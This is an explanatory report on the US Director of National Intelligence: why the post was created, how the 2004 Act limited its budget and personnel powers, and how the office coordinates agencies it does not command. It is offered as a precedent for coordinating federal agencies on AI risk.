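# The Director of National Intelligence as a precedent for coordinating federal agencies on AI risk

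## What is the Director of National Intelligence, and why was the post created?

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the United States intelligence community, the federal organizations that do intelligence work, and serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser. Congress created the post in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 (the 2004 Act), three years after the September 11 attacks and while investigators were still examining why the intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been so wrong. The first Director, the diplomat John Negroponte, took office in April 2005. He had his own staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), but nearly all the agencies he had to lead belonged to cabinet departments, whose secretaries kept command of them. A federal coordinator for AI risk would face a similar difficulty with any agency that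 already answers to someone else.

### A federation with several owners

The Director's office is a small part of the intelligence community. In *Leadership Reflections on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, Hayden, McConnell and colleagues (2024) count 18 organizations, roughly 200,000 people and more than $100 billion in yearly spending. The ODNI employs about 1,750 of those people, under 1 percent of the government's intelligence workforce. Three of the four writers ran the office in its first years, Negroponte and Mike McConnell as the first two Directors and Michael Hayden as Negroponte's deputy.

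When Congress took up reform in 2004, the intelligence community had 15 members. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on reorganizing the government, lists them by department. Eight were in the Defense Department. Three of these collect intelligence for the whole government: the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) handles imagery, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and launches the satellites. The other five, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, mainly serve the military. State, Treasury and Energy each had an intelligence office. The FBI belonged to the Justice Department, and the new Department of Homeland Security had two members, one of them in the Coast Guard. The CIA was the only member outside any department.

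The Defense Department's share of the intelligence budget was even larger than its share of the intelligence community's member agencies. Robert Gates, who had once headed the community, wrote in June 2004 that agencies under the secretary of defense spent more than 80 percent of the foreign intelligence budget (quoted in Best 2004, *Intelligence Community Reorganization*, a briefing for Congress).

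Line authority is the legal power to give an organization orders and to control its money and staff. The secretary of defense has it over the NSA. A coordinator is an official charged with making several organizations work together without line authority over them, and so has to rely on setting priorities, reviewing budgets, persuading people, and occasionally appealing to the president. According to Van Hook, a historian on the ODNI's staff, McConnell told the Senate in February 2008 that the law of 1947 had produced an "overseer" and the 2004 Act a "coordinator" or "integrator", still well short of a director who can direct. Senator John Warner remarked that McConnell lacked the line authority that senators thought they had meant to give him, and McConnell agreed.

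The CIA is a partial exception, since its director reports through the DNI. But Hayden and his co-authors write that the DNI has no true operational control even over the CIA. They say the 2004 Act gave the DNI meaningful direction and control only over the ODNI's own staff.

### One person, three jobs

Until 2005 the nominal head of the intelligence community was the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who also ran the CIA and advised the president. Hayden and colleagues trace complaints about this combination of roles back to review panels in 1948. Zelikow (2012), in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, recounts two early proposals for change. In January 1961 President Eisenhower's board of intelligence advisers proposed that the DCI hand over much of the daily running of the CIA to a chief of staff, and that the government consider separating the two posts completely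 if a trial period brought no improvement. Ten years later James Schlesinger, then a budget official under President Nixon, suggested a "director of national intelligence" who would receive most of the intelligence money. Van Hook counts about twenty commissions, committees and panels between 1947 and 2004, and the Congressional Joint Inquiry Into 9/11 complained in its *Recommendations* (2002) that the government had never carried out some of their most significant proposals on structure.

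Part of the trouble was that running the CIA and briefing the president filled more than a working day, which left the DCI little time to coordinate the intelligence community. Several members of a panel advising DCI George Tenet in the late 1990s said that one of the roles had to suffer, and that it was almost always the coordinating one, according to *Intelligence Reform* (Hadley, Allen and McLaughlin, 2024). The DCI also had a conflict of interest, because he had to divide resources among agencies while heading one of them. Lederman, who had worked on the Commission's staff, makes this point in *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*.

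The most serious problem was the DCI's lack of authority. He could not move money or people out of a department's agency unless the department's secretary agreed. The government kept the intelligence budget secret by hiding it inside other budgets, mostly Defense's, so the agencies outside the CIA got their money from their own secretaries. Lederman explains that because the DCI did not handle this money, he did not know where unspent funds were and could not shift them to a new threat. He also could not slow funding to an agency that ignored him.

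In December 1998, for example, Tenet wrote in a memorandum to the intelligence community that it was at war with al Qaeda and should spare no resources. The memorandum had little effect. The director of the NSA did not think it applied to his agency, while CIA officials thought it applied to the other agencies.

Not everyone agreed that the DCI lacked power. In August 2004 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, circulated an options paper observing that DCIs had "never fully exercised" their existing authority over budgets. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, told the Commission's executive director, Philip Zelikow, that Congress need only strengthen the existing post. If DCIs had simply not used their powers, a new title would not make anyone use them. Lederman replies that the DCI's formal powers were worth little without control of funds, and that the DCI's interest in the CIA gave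 him a reason not to press other agencies. The Tenet memorandum fits that account fairly well, though it can't show what a more stubborn DCI with the same powers might have achieved.

### Two failures of opposite kinds

The September 11 attacks turned this old managerial complaint into a political one. In January 2000 US intelligence officers tracked some of the future hijackers in Kuala Lumpur and then lost the trail. In Zelikow's view, a proper plan would have given tasks to several CIA stations, the NSA, the FBI, the State Department and immigration officers at American ports of entry. Nobody had the job of writing one. The 9/11 Commission found that in each missed opportunity it examined, "no one was firmly in charge" of the case and able to draw information from anywhere in the government and assign work across agencies. The agencies sometimes cooperated, but the commissioners distinguished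 cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define it together from the start.

Agencies also failed to share information, both internally and with each other. The best-known obstacle was the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigation, a set of rules and habits that discouraged the FBI from collecting intelligence it could not use in a prosecution and kept foreign intelligence officers and law enforcement apart. Best explains that officials had put up many of these barriers to keep anyone from using foreign intelligence agencies against people in the United States, as had happened to opponents of the Vietnam War.

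Some critics of the reform argued that if the wall was the main obstacle, the remedy was to lower it, which Congress had already done in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Best adds that the Commission's list of ten missed chances to stop the plot contains no misstep by the NSA or any other Defense agency, even though the fight in 2004 was mostly about Defense agencies. The commissioners answered that the problems labeled "information sharing" were symptoms of having no one in charge.

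That answer is persuasive for Kuala Lumpur, but the case most directly supports creating a body that plans operations across agencies. The Commission proposed one, the National Counterterrorism Center. Zelikow's outline of June 2004 put the center first and suggested only a stronger DCI, but the commissioners pressed for a new director. The argument for a director with power over budgets depends more on the Tenet memorandum and on the congressional inquiry's finding that nobody had moved resources toward al Qaeda.

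The Iraq war added to the pressure for reform. Analysts had underestimated the threat before September 11 for lack of imagination, but before the 2003 invasion they overestimated one for lack of rigor, holding to old assumptions about Saddam Hussein and playing down evidence that did not fit. In February 2004 President Bush set up a separate commission on this failure, which later judged the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on Iraqi weapons. Congress created the post before the commission finished. Hadley and colleagues, who include Bush's former deputy national security adviser, see a shared cause behind the two errors: the president heard too little, or nothing, of the views of agencies other than the CIA. A director who did not run the CIA might correct that.

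Zelikow is wary of treating the reform as a simple response to events. He notes that the idea of a DNI had the advantage of already existing, and quotes the historian Ernest May's remark that Washington is full of "solutions in search of problems."

### What the Commission proposed and what Congress passed

The Commission published its report on July 22, 2004, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Senator John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, endorsed all its recommendations the same day. On August 2, Bush announced that he too wanted a national intelligence director who would "oversee and coordinate" intelligence work (the title changed at the last minute). McLaughlin, by then acting DCI, stood beside him in the Rose Garden and came away thinking the president would not commit to much more than coordination.

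The Commission had asked for a good deal more.

| | 9/11 Commission's proposal | 2004 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the director sits | In the Executive Office of the President | In a separate new office |
| Who receives the national intelligence money | The director, who passes it to the agencies | Mostly the departments, with the DNI directing how they allot it |
| Whether the total is public | Yes | No |
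| Moving money to new priorities | The director may do it | The DNI may do it within limits |
| Choosing agency heads | The director approves the nominations and sends them to the president | The DNI has no final power to hire and fire |

The secrecy of the total intelligence budget helped determine who controlled the money. As long as the total remained secret, Congress had to keep hiding the money in the defense budget, which passes through the secretary of defense. Publishing the total would have let Congress appropriate the money directly to the director. Bush rejected publication in August, and Zelikow thinks he may not have realized that this also left Defense in control of the collection agencies' funds.

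In the same weeks, the White House rejected a more radical option, which was to move the NSA, NGA and NRO out of the Defense Department. Bush, Vice President Cheney and Rice thought this too disruptive in wartime; August 2004 was among the most violent periods of the war in Iraq. Hayden, then director of the NSA, and James Clapper, director of the NGA, had been open to the idea, and Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld reprimanded them for it. With McLaughlin, they drew up a plan to place the CIA, NSA and NGA under a director with full authority over budgets and personnel, because they thought a weak new director would be the worst outcome. McLaughlin sent the plan to the White House and recalls in his contribution to Hadley and Allen's article that nobody acknowledged it.

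The Commission wanted to put the new director in the White House, but opposition from Democrats ruled this out. Many of them believed that the White House had distorted the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Few people outside the negotiations could see that this also removed a possible way to win the Defense Department's support. John Lehman, a commissioner and a friend of Rumsfeld's, had worked on his draft with Rumsfeld's intelligence chief, Stephen Cambone. Lehman hoped that Defense might accept a strong director who sat in the White House and so within the president's own chain of command. It is doubtful that Rumsfeld would have agreed, given how hard he fought for his budgets that autumn.

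The Senate and House began with very different bills. The Senate bill, written by Senators Susan Collins and Joseph Lieberman, gave the director full authority over the national intelligence budget, made the budget total public, and let the director move people and money without a department secretary's consent, though it left the three big collection agencies in the Defense Department. The Senate passed it on October 6 by 96 votes to 2. The House bill kept the total secret and gave the director less authority and only a skeletal staff. It passed two days later, 282 to 134.

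### Why the Pentagon and its committee resisted

Defense officials had a serious argument for keeping control of the intelligence their forces used. Since the Gulf War of 1991, the armed forces had come to depend on national satellites and intercepts in combat, especially to get precise locations for guided weapons. Rumsfeld held that if his department was responsible for winning wars, it had to control the intelligence it needed to win them. Cambone told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2004 that intelligence and operations were becoming hard to separate. A deputy secretary of defense in the Clinton administration had defended the department's control in similar terms in 1996, so the position did not come only from Rumsfeld's temperament.

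The arrangement had drawbacks for everyone else. Some observers blamed it in part for the failure to warn of India's nuclear test in May 1998, when American satellites were busy supporting forces in the Persian Gulf. Best also notes that, inside the Defense Department itself, the services buy equipment while separate commands control operations. This weakens the military case, because a DNI could likewise decide which satellites to buy while the secretary of defense controlled the agencies that ran them.

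The House Armed Services Committee also had a stake, because it oversaw the secretary of defense and a transfer of his power would threaten its reach. Its chairman, Representative Duncan Hunter, became the most important opponent of the Senate bill. At his request, General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent him a letter dated October 21, 2004. Myers asked that the combat support agencies, including the NSA, NGA and NRO, submit their budgets to the new director through the secretary of defense and receive their appropriated money the same way. He wrote that this would ensure the budgets accommodated the capabilities needed for war.

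Hunter published the letter. Many readers took Myers to mean that a director with strong budget powers would endanger troops in the field. Few politicians wanted to face that charge in wartime, less than two weeks before an election. The letter also conflicted with the administration's position. Three days earlier, Rice and the White House budget director had told the negotiators that the president preferred the Senate's stronger budget provisions. Myers had gone outside normal channels, though Van Hook notes that he was legally obliged to answer the chairman. Frank Lautenberg, one of the Senate's negotiators, complained that the letter had hardened attitudes in the House, and the talks stalled until after the election.

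### The bargain in Section 1018

After winning re-election, Bush made the bill his top priority for the closing session of Congress. The Senate negotiators dropped their demand to publish the total intelligence budget and accepted limits on the director's power to move money and staff. The only remaining dispute was over Section 1018, a clause about the chain of command.

The clause came from the White House. Its September draft bill contained a "preservation of authorities" provision, and according to Zelikow, David Addington in Cheney's office wrote the chain-of-command language to placate Rumsfeld. In their October letter, Rice and her colleague asked for both this protection for cabinet secretaries and the stronger budget powers for the director. These requests conflicted, and some people later called the clause a "poison pill".

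In mid-November negotiators thought they had a text. Representative Jane Harman said that everyone, including Hunter, had agreed to it, but that within a week it was no longer enough. Over the first weekend of December, White House staff and congressional aides searched a thesaurus for a word that would protect the secretaries without crippling the director. They chose "does not abrogate", which Collins and Lieberman accepted, as did Hunter and then Cheney.

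As enacted, Section 1018 requires the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the DNI's authority "respects and does not abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of the department heads. Best's report, which cites the bill's text of November 20, quotes a version in which the guidelines had to "maintain" those responsibilities. The final wording is arguably slightly more favorable to the Director, since someone can affect a responsibility without abolishing it. But it left the boundary between the Director's power and a secretary's to guidelines that the president would write later. In the meantime, a secretary who disliked a request from the Director could cite the clause in objecting to it.

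The House passed the compromise by 336 votes to 75 and the Senate by 89 to 2, and Bush signed it on December 17, 2004. Hunter thought the compromise had averted a catastrophe. Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, saw only "marginally improved" budget powers. Lieberman promised that the law would change everything.

In late 2002, two years before the post was created, Bush's own board of intelligence advisers, led by former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, privately recommended a DNI, but only if the president gave the post authority over the national agencies' budgets and personnel. Otherwise, the board would rather leave the DCI with his several jobs than put a "bureaucratically impotent official" in charge. The DNI received some of that authority, but considerably less than the board wanted, which left it unclear whether the office could integrate agencies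 that other people command.

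## What powers over money and staff did the law give?

Most of the Director's powers are in section 3024 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, which contains the central provisions of the 2004 Act. Twelve later acts have amended the section. The latest, in December 2025, removed the Director's power to transfer staff between agencies, so older descriptions of the office include a power it no longer has.

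The DNI has power over budgets, though the office is often mistakenly described as having none. The DNI decides how much each agency's national intelligence work should get in the budget that goes to the president, and directs the release of the money once Congress has appropriated it. The DNI has less freedom to move money mid-year, and little say over what the Defense Department spends on intelligence for its own forces.

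### Two intelligence budgets

The National Intelligence Program funds intelligence that serves the government as a whole, including the CIA and the national work of the big collection agencies in the Defense Department. The Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence the armed forces need for their own operations. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the national program in fiscal year 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The military program received $27.8 billion that year, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, which cited a Defense Department announcement. The national program therefore received a little under three-quarters of the total.

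The more recent figures are only for what the administration requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists fiscal year 2026 requests of $81.9 billion for the national program and $33.6 billion for the military one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the same $81.9 billion for the 2027 national request.

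For the national program, the Director sends guidance, based on the president's priorities, to the agencies and to the secretaries above them. They send back proposals. The Director then has the power to "develop and determine" a single consolidated budget, which goes to the president for approval along with any comments from the secretaries. The president and Congress can change the figures, but a secretary who dislikes them can only complain to the president.

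Caryn Wagner, the program's first chief financial officer, considers those words the most important gain in the law. In *Managing IC Resources Before and After IRTPA*, Wagner (2024) recalls that the Defense Department usually accepted the DCI's budget decisions under the old arrangement, and that disputes over expensive satellites sometimes went to the White House. In August 2004 President Bush had tried to settle the matter with an executive order that gave the DCI clear authority over building the national budget. Defense officials got some of the order's provisions weakened in the 2004 Act, but she thinks most of the gains survived.

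The Director only "participates" when the secretary of defense develops the military budget. The secretary must consult the Director before moving military program money to another use, but does not need the Director's agreement.

### Releasing the money

After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, releases it to agencies in portions (apportionment) and can attach conditions. Wagner writes that the DCI's authority had effectively ended by then.

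Under the 2004 Act, OMB must apportion national program money "at the exclusive direction" of the DNI. The idea came from John Schuhart, a member of the staff that had helped the DCI manage the intelligence community. It achieved some of what a separate intelligence appropriation would have done, without making the budget total public. After the office opened, Wagner and her colleagues worked out procedures with OMB and began adding footnotes to the apportionment documents to restrict how agencies could spend particular funds. This lets a DNI attach conditions to an agency's money without first persuading the secretary of its department.

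Section 3024 limits this power by making apportionment subject to the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricts how far officials may hold back money that Congress has told them to spend. The money also still passes through the departments, whose comptrollers, the officials who handle the accounts, must pass it on promptly. If a comptroller disregards the Director's instructions, the Director must report this to the president and Congress within 15 days, but the section gives the Director no power to discipline or replace the comptroller. In December 2022 Congress slightly strengthened the Director's oversight by requiring, rather than just allowing, audits and evaluations of how agencies carry out the program.

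### Why money seldom moves between departments

The law gives the Director the same budget power over every agency in the national program, but in practice that power has been weakest over agencies outside the Defense Department, such as the FBI. This mattered because the reform was meant to join foreign and domestic intelligence against terrorism.

Wagner attributes the difficulty to the fixed budget total and the way OMB divides its work. If the DNI wants to give the FBI more within a fixed total, the money has to come from elsewhere in the program, almost certainly from the Defense Department, which has most of it. OMB has five resource management offices, each with its own spending total, and the national program has funds in three of them. Moving money from Defense to the FBI therefore raises one office's total and lowers another's. For years, statutory caps on defense and non-defense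 spending made this even harder.

While Wagner was in the job, her office believed it had made such a shift once. The FBI's intelligence work got an increase, but OMB left the FBI's overall total unchanged, so the Bureau paid for it out of law enforcement. Later, under James Clapper, the office moved some Defense Department money to agencies outside the department until the congressional subcommittees on defense appropriations noticed and refused to support any more transfers. Clapper also negotiated a memorandum with OMB and the FBI that let him review the FBI's budget before it became final.

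Several Directors have said they had more influence over the military program than over the non-Defense parts of the national program, even though they determine the national program's budget and the law gives them only a part in discussing the military program's. Wagner attributes the good relations with the military program partly to a 2007 decision by Director McConnell and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates to give the Pentagon's intelligence chief a second title on the Director's staff. The Director has real power to determine a budget, but must use it within a system that sorts money by department, which the 2004 Act did not change.

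### Moving money during the year

Stricter rules apply to money that Congress has already appropriated. No department may move national program funds to another use without the Director's approval, unless it follows procedures the Director has set. This lets the Director veto a secretary's attempt to spend an agency's intelligence money on something else.

The DNI needs the OMB director's approval to move money. The DNI must also consult the head of the department that would lose or receive the funds, or the CIA director if the CIA is affected, but an ordinary transfer does not require the department head's agreement. The money must go to a higher-priority intelligence activity, and the move must meet an emergent need, make a program more effective or increase efficiency. The money may not go into the DNI's or the CIA's contingency reserves. The DNI must follow the usual procedures for notifying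 Congress and attach a report explaining the move.

Section 3024 limits how much the Director can take from a department or agency in one fiscal year. The total must be less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of the national program funds available to that department or agency. The Director needs the department head's consent to exceed either limit, or to move any amount if doing so would end an acquisition program. A secretary may delegate this decision only to the deputy secretary.

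For the CIA, the agency's own director must concur, so an official who reports to the DNI can refuse a large transfer, just as a cabinet secretary can.

Congress has not raised the dollar ceiling since 2004. It equals about 0.2 percent of the national program in 2025, though it applies to each department or agency separately. The law applies the ceilings to "any department or agency, as appropriate," which leaves some doubt about what counts as a department or agency. If the Defense Department counts as a single unit, all its intelligence agencies share one allowance of just under $150 million, and the Director has much less freedom than if each agency had its own.

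#### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the DNI wants to move $120 million from a Defense Department agency with $2 billion in national program funds to a more urgent program elsewhere. Nobody has moved money out of the agency that year, the transfer would not end an acquisition program, and the ceilings apply to each agency separately.

The $120 million is under the dollar ceiling of $150 million but over the percentage ceiling, which is $100 million (5 percent of $2 billion). The DNI needs OMB's approval and the concurrence of the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. The agency's director has no legal say. If the secretary refuses, the DNI can still move just under $100 million.

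Now suppose the agency has $4 billion in program funds. Five percent is $200 million, so the $150 million ceiling is the lower one. The transfer falls below both, and the DNI can make it with OMB's approval after consulting the secretary, even if the secretary objects. But the ceilings apply to the total taken during the year, so the DNI could then move only a little under $30 million more out of the agency that year without consent. The percentage is the lower ceiling only for agencies with less than $3 billion in program funds.

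The DNI could still cut $120 million from the agency's next annual budget, where the ceilings do not apply. The president and Congress would have to accept the cut. The law therefore gives the Director more power over plans made well in advance than over responses to unexpected events.

### Moving people

Until December 18, 2025, the Director could also transfer staff between intelligence agencies for up to two years at a time. OMB had to approve each transfer, which had to follow procedures that the Director developed with the heads of the departments concerned. The law gave department heads no explicit veto over individual transfers, but they had an opportunity to add one when they helped write the procedures. Under a special rule, the Director could move up to 100 people to a new national intelligence center in its first twelve months. These transfers also required OMB's approval, as well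 as consultation with the relevant congressional committees, but not procedures agreed with the departments.

Congress repealed the whole subsection on transferring personnel, and the Director's power to establish new centers, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. The act left the rules on money almost unchanged.

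The repeal was part of a wider reduction of the office. The same act ordered the Director to close the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center within 180 days and put an official on the ODNI's staff in charge of its work. It also closed the ODNI's Office of Engagement, and gave the Director 120 days to send Congress a target size for the office, counting employees, detailees and contractors. (A detailee is an employee whom a home agency lends to another office for a limited time.)

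The Director can still set personnel policies for the whole intelligence community after consulting the agencies and their departments. In December 2023 Congress made these policies "binding" and told the Director to require assignments between agencies over the course of a career, which the law had previously told the Director only to encourage. The Director also decides which senior posts require service in more than one agency. People who serve on the Director's staff must be promoted at least as often as colleagues who stay in their home agencies. The policies may not conflict with the armed forces' own personnel rules.

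These powers influence careers over many years. They help less in a crisis, when a Director might want to move fifty particular analysts to another agency within days. The Director now depends on agencies agreeing to lend people for such moves, and they have not always been willing. Wagner recalls that before 2005 the agencies left many posts on the DCI's coordinating staff unfilled, so the staff was always short of people and, worse, of people who knew particular programs well.

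### Setting priorities and sharing information

Section 3024 also gives the Director power over what the agencies do with their money and staff. The Director sets priorities for collecting and analyzing national intelligence and can "manage and direct" the agencies' tasking, for instance when two of them want the same satellite. The president can suspend this power, and the secretary of defense can also task national systems under arrangements agreed with the Director. For intelligence units outside the national program, the Director's tasking is only advisory.

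The Director is entitled to see all national intelligence that any federal body collects, except where the president, a law, or guidelines agreed with the attorney general restrict access. The 2021 text of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title also requires the Director's approval for purchases of information technology that the national program pays for and that forms part of the agencies' common architecture. An agency that wants to buy an incompatible system with that money may therefore need the Director's approval.

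### Agency heads, the CIA director and major purchases

Under the *National Security Act of 1947*, which the 2004 Act amended, the DNI can block some candidates to head intelligence agencies but cannot install a preferred one. A department secretary must obtain the DNI's concurrence before appointing or recommending someone to head the NSA, NGA or NRO, or any of several intelligence offices in other departments, including State, Treasury and Homeland Security. If the DNI withholds concurrence, the secretary cannot go ahead, though both may take the disagreement to the president. For the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the secretary of defense only has to consult the DNI.

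The arrangement is different at the CIA, which has no secretary above it. When the CIA directorship is vacant, the DNI recommends a candidate to the president, who makes the nomination, subject to Senate confirmation. The CIA director reports to the DNI about the agency's activities. But the president can nominate someone else, and the DNI cannot dismiss a CIA director, so a director who is close to the president has little to fear from a DNI who is not.

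The important decisions about large purchases such as satellites come at "milestones", when a program needs approval to enter its next phase. If the national program pays for an entire major system, the Director alone makes the milestone decision, except in the Defense Department, where the Director and the secretary of defense decide jointly. If they cannot agree, the president decides. The joint rule covers the NRO's satellites, which have been among the most expensive and disputed items in the intelligence budget.

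### Section 1018 as a brake

Section 1018, the clause over which the 2004 bill nearly failed, appears in the U.S. Code as a note rather than as part of section 3024. It protects broad statutory responsibilities but does not take back any particular power. Federal law gives the secretary of defense "authority, direction, and control" over the whole Defense Department, so almost any instruction from the Director to the NSA, NGA or NRO bears on the secretary's responsibilities.

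Bush set out a procedure for such conflicts in July 2008, when he revised Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981. Under the revised order, agencies are to carry out the Director's directives. A department head who believes that a directive violates Section 1018 must raise the matter with the Director, the National Security Council or the president, so an agency cannot simply ignore a directive because its lawyers find it doubtful. The order does not clearly settle whether the agency must comply during the dispute, which can take a while if it goes to the president.

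Section 1018 probably adds little where section 3024 sets a precise rule, and matters more where the wording is general, as with the Director's power to "manage and direct" tasking or to write personnel policies. If the law lets the Director move $120 million after consulting a secretary, the secretary can hardly argue that the lack of consent abrogates a responsibility, because Congress has already decided whose consent is necessary. But suppose the Director ordered the NSA to reassign a group of linguists to another target. The secretary could call that interference with the command of a Defense agency, and neither law defines exactly where tasking ends and command begins. Even an objection the president would reject may get the Director to soften the order, since few Directors would want to take every dispute to the president.

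The 2008 order also required department heads and the Director to consult each other before removing the heads of major intelligence agencies such as the NSA. If they disagree, either can recommend the removal to the president. The order let the Director recommend the removal of the CIA director, and required the secretary of defense to consult the Director before appointing the Pentagon's intelligence chief. It also gave the Director a larger role in setting policy for intelligence arrangements with foreign governments. Another president could withdraw any of these provisions with a new order, but could not withdraw the powers in section 3024 that way.

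### What Congress added in 2010

Two years later Congress passed the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010 (Public Law 111-259), which gave the Director a way to respond when an agency fails. The Director can conduct an "accountability review" of an agency or its staff, and must do so after deciding that one is necessary. The review may lead to a recommendation to discipline or dismiss people, but the agency head decides whether to follow it. A head who refuses must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members control the agency's budget.

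The act also let the Director send national program funds to departments outside the program, either to develop shared systems for collecting, processing or distributing intelligence or to close critical gaps in information sharing. Until 2010 the Director could move these funds only within the program. A companion provision in the U.S. Code lets the receiving departments accept and use the money. Transfers still need OMB's approval and must stay within the ceilings. The act also let the Director authorize agencies to use some of the CIA's flexible purchasing powers and to offer higher pay for a few posts that need exceptional expertise.

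A separate clause requires the Director to perform other functions that the president assigns. The clause covered any function until March 2022, when Congress limited it to "intelligence-related functions". Since December 2024, the Director has also had to notify the congressional intelligence committees in writing immediately after receiving such an assignment. A president who wanted the Director to coordinate work outside intelligence would now need another legal basis or would have to argue that the work was intelligence-related.

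### The powers in summary

In the table, "full" means no department head can block the Director, though the president and Congress still can. "Shared" means the Director needs another official's agreement or can only block that official's choice.

| Power | Extent | Who can block or overrule the Director |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the National Intelligence Program budget | Full | The president, then Congress |
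| Determine the Military Intelligence Program budget | Absent; the Director participates | The secretary of defense decides |
| Direct the release of national program money | Full, within the impoundment laws | No department head, though comptrollers handle the money |
| Stop departments from diverting national program money | Full | No department head |
| Move national program money below both ceilings | Shared | OMB |
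| Move money at or above either ceiling, or end an acquisition program by doing so | Shared | OMB; the department head or, for the CIA, its director |
| Transfer staff between agencies | Absent since December 2025 | Agencies decide whether to lend people |
| Create new intelligence centers | Absent since December 2025 | Congress would have to restore the power |
| Set personnel policies | Full, after consultation, except for the armed forces' own rules | A secretary may object under Section 1018 |
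| Direct the tasking of national intelligence | Shared | The president; the secretary of defense under agreed arrangements |
| Choose the heads of the NSA, NGA and NRO | Shared | The secretary of defense, who proposes the candidates; the president |
| Choose the CIA director | Shared; the Director recommends | The president and the Senate |
| Dismiss agency heads | Absent; the Director may recommend it | The department head or the president |
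| Approve major systems outside the Defense Department | Full, if the national program pays for all of it | No department head |
| Approve major systems in the Defense Department | Shared | The secretary of defense; the president breaks ties |
| Discipline an agency's staff after a failure | Absent; the Director may recommend it | The agency head, who must explain a refusal to Congress |

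## How does the office coordinate agencies it does not command?

The Director of National Intelligence can write rules for every intelligence agency but cannot dismiss an agency head who neglects them. Much of the office's work is therefore giving agencies reasons to comply.

The most detailed accounts of how the office coordinates agencies come from people who ran the programs. Many of them wrote for a December 2024 special issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*. The foreword acknowledges that the contributors generally favor the 2004 Act and that none is a critic, though two former CIA leaders interviewed in the issue, Michael Morell and Andrew Makridis, are lukewarm about several of its results.

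### Common standards for analysis

The DNI makes policy for the agencies through Intelligence Community Directives, including Directive 203, which covers analysis. Barry Zulauf, who once led the ODNI unit that administers Directive 203, says analysts learn to understand their sources, explain what is uncertain, separate intelligence from their own judgment, and consider alternative explanations. The 2004 Act required standards of this kind.

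Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director for analysis, had to put that requirement into practice. He hired a Georgetown historian, Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, to build the standards unit, which evaluated the agencies' work on selected topics and set up a joint course for new analysts, Analysis 101. Fingar admits that most of the standards repackaged methods that good analysts already used. He hoped that common training would persuade analysts to trust work from other agencies, since agencies had often built morale by disparaging one another.

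The agencies had several reasons to cooperate. Their senior managers of analysis had begun meeting informally before the Act passed, and many had known each other for years. Fingar also promised analysts that he would not move them or restructure their agencies. Congress wanted an annual report on the quality of analysis, so his office sent one report covering all the agencies together. It gave each agency its own results privately and offered to help, which the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI eagerly accepted. Because the results were private, an agency could admit a weakness without giving its rivals an argument against it, but Congress could not tell from the report which agencies were doing badly.

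The smaller agencies generally welcomed Analysis 101, but Fingar says that one of the largest, which he does not name, put up almost insurmountable resistance. He still had an easier time than the other deputy directors, who he says met hostility and passive resistance.

### Writing rules by consensus

ODNI staff usually negotiated a directive with the agencies before the Director issued it. Hayden and colleagues write that these negotiations helped the staff win the agencies' support for reform, but that the staff's preference for consensus also delayed reform and gave agencies chances to challenge the Director's authority.

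David Shedd, who ran policy at ODNI from 2007, had to replace the directives of the Director of Central Intelligence. He recalls painstaking negotiations with agencies that resisted any change they thought would reduce their authority. The agreements settled the disputes but, in Shedd's view, left inefficiencies in place. An agency that disliked a proposed rule could try to soften its wording during negotiations instead of disobeying it later.

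### Sharing information

Some of the hardest negotiations concerned the "originator controlled" marking, which lets the agency that produced a report decide who else may have it. Agencies used such restrictions to keep reports from analysts at other agencies who held the same clearances. Fingar's staff cited the 2004 Act to argue that analysts, rather than the people who collected intelligence, should decide which intelligence the analysts needed. After a long fight, Directive 501 on finding and distributing information came out in January 2009, a few weeks after Fingar left.

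A searchable catalog, the Library of National Intelligence, partly solved the problem. An analyst could use it to learn that a report existed and who had access to it. The agency that wrote the report could still withhold the contents, but the analyst knew what to ask for.

Fingar's office also built A-Space, a shared online workspace that the press called "Facebook for Spies". More than 100 analysts helped design it. Use was voluntary, but Fingar says the rate of use passed 90 percent within weeks. Only analysts listed in a directory of expertise could enter. Earlier versions of the directory had failed, partly because analysts feared that other offices would use it to poach them. Access to A-Space probably gave them a reason to sign up anyway.

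### Setting priorities

The National Intelligence Priorities Framework ranks the subjects on which the government wants intelligence. Fingar's staff revised it and set up regular procedures for updating collection priorities. The DNI also publishes a National Intelligence Strategy, which shapes the agencies' priorities and guides their budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016). Because the DNI determines the national intelligence budget, agency heads have an incentive to show that their programs serve the Director's priorities.

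But most agencies have to serve their own department as well as the DNI, and even with a ranking, an agency's managers still have to decide which officers should drop other work. The FBI had particular trouble with this. John Pistole, a former FBI deputy director, and Valerie Caproni, its former general counsel, recall that before the 2004 Act the FBI received the intelligence community's priorities but its Office of Intelligence could not require anyone to collect intelligence on them. The Bureau judged its agents by arrests and prosecutions, and many agents disliked taking direction from analysts.

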